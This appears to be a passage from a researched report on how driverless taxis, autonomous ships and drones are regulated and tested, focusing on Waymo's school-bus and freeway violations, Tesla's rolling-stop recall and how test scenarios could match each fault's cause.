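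Anduril has a point, since trials exist to find faults and a programme that never records one is probably testing too gently. But that defence holds only if the engineers find the cause of a fault, correct it and repeat the same scene with the new software, and if the officials who approve the boat see both results.

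## Civil approval and the record in service

The armed patrol boat would need approval from three senior officials before full development, but a driverless taxi in the United States needs no federal approval of its driving software. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, which cover parts such as brakes and lights but not whether the software obeys a stop sign. States decide who may operate driverless vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, intervenes when it suspects a defect. The UN and Britain want more evidence before these vehicles enter service.

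### What four authorities accept as proof

| Authority | Who tests | What they examine | What counts as a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | The manufacturer, then a national approval authority or its laboratory | Safety management, safety case, track and road tests | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Corrections or loss of approval |
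| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company, with the government deciding | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | An acceptable standard of safety and an acceptably low risk of traffic offences | Compliance notices, fines, suspension or withdrawal |
| California | The company, with the DMV reviewing | Test miles, safety case, incident reports | A permit for each stage, from testing with a driver to public service | Notices of noncompliance, operating limits, suspension |
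| US federal recalls | The company, with NHTSA investigating afterwards | Complaints, crashes, violations | There is no pass, only the absence of a known safety defect | Recall and possible penalties |

The UN's first regulation in this field, from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways by themselves. It includes a rare numerical standard for a careful human driver, who is modelled as taking 0.4 seconds to notice the risk when another car cuts in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The system has to avoid any cut-in collision that this driver could have avoided. A UN working group agreed a much broader draft for driverless vehicles in January 2026, and the UN's forum for vehicle rules was due to vote on it that June. The draft relies mainly on an audited safety case because nobody can write a separate test for every situation on the road.

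Britain's Act defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament accepted that driverless cars will sometimes break the rules, but it didn't put a number on "acceptably low". The Act also requires a statement of safety principles meant to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Five human drivers passed the same Austin school bus as the Waymo taxi in January 2026, but a careful and competent driver would have waited. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

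NHTSA has used a similar standard informally. In an earlier inquiry into Waymo, it objected to collisions with clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

California's 2026 rules require companies to test lighter vehicles for at least 50,000 miles at each stage before moving to the next. Completing those miles without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about one per 17,000 miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week could still commit about 120 violations a week. The mileage requirement is a reasonable way to exclude immature systems, but it provides little evidence about rare situations.

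Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. Before that, officers had no driver to ticket, so when San Bruno police stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had to let it go. The notices give the DMV a record of violations that cause no crash, but the count depends on how often officers are watching.

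### Ships and drones

The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one by 2030. The code sets goals, such as keeping a proper lookout, and lets each ship's national authority decide whether the design meets them. A human master remains responsible for the ship, even when working from an office on shore. The code would not cover a naval patrol boat, although a designer could still use the code's goals.

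Drones provide the clearest example of a vehicle that refuses forbidden actions, and of a manufacturer removing the refusal. DJI, the largest maker of small drones, used geofencing to stop its drones from taking off in restricted areas. In January 2025 it replaced the geofencing in the United States with a warning that the pilot can dismiss, arguing that responsibility belongs with the operator. US rules hadn't required the geofencing. After the change, a tester could no longer check that the drone never took off near an airport, only that it always gave the warning.

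For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the main additional criterion is avoiding other aircraft. Under rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed in 2025, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards, and drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. Tests should also include aircraft that don't broadcast their position, because those are harder to detect.

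### The school bus violations

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo taxi came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

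Austin's school district had already recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, according to its lawyers' letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one recording, a taxi drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

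Waymo did not pause. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. According to its report to NHTSA, it had already installed the corrected software on all of them between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved taxis still waiting for the new software, but that doesn't explain the later cases. The district had documented 23 incidents by late January, according to Education Week (2026), and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March, while children were boarding.

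NHTSA's inquiry into Waymo's software fix, opened on 6 November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025, but that the total is hidden in the public filing. It also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

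The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period before it was only about two months. In Austin, the district added four incidents to its count in the nine weeks after its letter. About three of those weeks were holidays, so the rate was roughly 0.7 per school week, down from 1.5. These numbers are small, but they suggest a real improvement, although the taxis still broke a very simple rule.

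### Why the taxis moved off

Waymo's taxis have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. According to the recall report, a taxi running this software and waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The correction stopped the software from ranking clearing the road above the duty to remain stopped.

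The ranking may have been wrong before August without anybody noticing. Waymo reported that the features already existed but the behaviour appeared only with the new release. An engineer who reviewed only the changed prediction code could easily have missed its effect on a different rule.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that this explains all the incidents. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that many of the taxis in the videos never visibly stopped or even slowed, and that there is no reason to make room for a bus with its stop arm out, because it isn't about to move. His first point is strong evidence of at least one other cause, since a taxi that never reacted to the bus probably wasn't choosing between two duties. Koopman also speculates that a larger switch to machine learning caused the problem, but the public documents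 don't establish this.

The Atlanta incident may have had a different cause, a perception failure. *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus partly blocked the driveway the taxi was leaving and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the taxi. This doesn't fully excuse the taxi's behavior, because a large yellow bus stopped in the road is a good reason to wait even when its signals are out of view.

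In Austin on 12 January, the taxi stopped and sent the remote assistant the right question, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Changing the order of two rules could not have prevented that error, so the same violation had at least two causes, and probably three.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote assistants use to decide that a taxi may proceed past a stopped school bus. It listed four behaviours to count as incidents: passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, passing one that is doing so, passing one that is finishing, and passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. The last is the easiest to test because a camera on the bus can show whether it happened. Waymo risked penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer, with a maximum of about $139 million.

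### Waymo's reply

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the taxis were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). When the company announced the recall, he said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that its behaviour "should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

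The wider crash record supports him on injuries. The company now reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, with three against an expected 58. In one widely reported crash in January 2026, one of its taxis braked but hit a student in the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports minor injuries.

His claim about school buses is harder to check. Koopman divides Waymo's 24 recorded violations in Austin by its roughly 200 taxis there, and compares the resulting 12 per cent with a figure of about 1 per cent for local human drivers. This is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi that drives all day may meet ten times as many school buses as a private car. His comparison of repeat offences is better. About 98 per cent of the drivers who received a ticket in one semester did not get a second, whereas the software that drives every Waymo taxi repeated the offence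 more than 20 times.

The right measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the vehicle passes illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each taxi had encountered a stopped school bus, and Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall. Waymo should therefore be able to publish a comparison between its taxis and human drivers, and until it does, outsiders have little reason to accept the claim.

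Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it could handle them. Its taxis could have avoided bus routes at certain times, and Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo would have lost some trips, but that loss is small compared with the risk to a child.

### Closed freeways

California's DMV acted much faster over a different violation. On 18 May 2026, Waymo taxis drove into active construction zones on freeways. In the recall that followed, according to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid such zones. The problem recurred after the taxis returned to the freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A day later,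 a taxi drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

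California could act within two days because it could restrict a permit it had issued. NHTSA had to investigate whether there was a defect, and it was still examining the school bus fix more than a year after opening its first inquiry. Permits are therefore better for stopping a repeated violation quickly, but recalls apply nationwide and leave a public explanation of the fault.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day because its taxis failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This fault resembles the school bus fault, as does the one behind the flood recall of May 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes taxis that detect a flooded lane and slow down but may not stop. In all three cases, the taxi starts to respond correctly but then drives on. Testers should continue each run until the bus has left, the officer has waved the taxi on or the taxi has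 turned away from the water.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" software, which a human driver must supervise, could let them roll through stop signs. Tesla had designed the software to cross all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

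The rolling-stop feature apparently worked as intended, and Tesla knew of no crashes it had caused. But US traffic laws require a full stop. The car would have passed a test against its specification, so this was a failure of validation, even if verification was perfect. Many human drivers also roll through empty junctions, and Tesla could argue that its cars did so under stricter conditions. That is an argument for changing the law, but a manufacturer shouldn't program thousands of cars to break the existing one. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

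In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations that Tesla presumably did not intend, including driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. By December the agency had counted about 80 violations and sent Tesla a detailed list of questions.

Some drivers reported that the car failed to stay stopped at a red light, though it may have detected the light correctly. Others reported that its screen showed the wrong signal colour, which suggests a perception error. NHTSA also found several incidents at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla took corrective action. That correction is only weak evidence that the car will behave properly at junctions with a similar layout, so testers should try those too.

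### Matching the check to the cause

| Cause | Example | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Tesla's rolling stops | A lawyer compares each intended behaviour with the law before anyone writes code |
| Missed perception | The Atlanta bus, by Waymo's account | Stage a stopped bus from many angles, with its lights or stop arm hidden |
| Wrong choice among conflicting rules | A taxi that moves to get out of a bus's way | Stage a stopped bus that the taxi appears to block, and require the taxi to stay |
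| Fix not tested widely enough | Bus violations after November 2025, and freeway incursions after May 2026 | Repeat every known incident, with variations, on the new software |

Ordinary test driving would probably have missed the school bus fault. Austin and Atlanta schools recorded about 25 violations in autumn 2025, while Waymo's whole fleet drove roughly 26 million miles. That is about one recorded violation per million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Testers could stage dozens of encounters in a day on a closed track with a borrowed bus.

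Engineers can tell a perception failure from a wrong choice by replaying an incident with perfect information about the bus, as the REBAR simulator allows for drones. They should also replay it with a false "No" from the remote assistant while the taxi's cameras show an extended stop arm. A better design would keep the taxi stopped until a second person agreed that it could go, because a needless minute's wait does far less harm than passing a bus that is unloading children. The company can also test its assistants by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work.

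Tests of a fix need to cover more than the fault engineers think they have found. After the November update, Waymo worked with Austin's school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, according to a company statement that Koopman quotes. This suggests its earlier tests hadn't covered enough of them. The three causes also need different test scenes, and a fix for one could pass all its own tests while the other two kept causing violations.

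Regulators can then monitor the record in service for long enough to detect a real change. If violations in Austin had continued at 1.5 per school week, 20 school weeks without a violation would be almost impossible. Such a run would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90 per cent, assuming that the taxis met as many buses as before. Late March to early November 2026 included about 20 school weeks, so Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is encouraging. However, a citation requires somebody to report the taxi and police to act, so NHTSA should compare the claim with the recordings from the buses.
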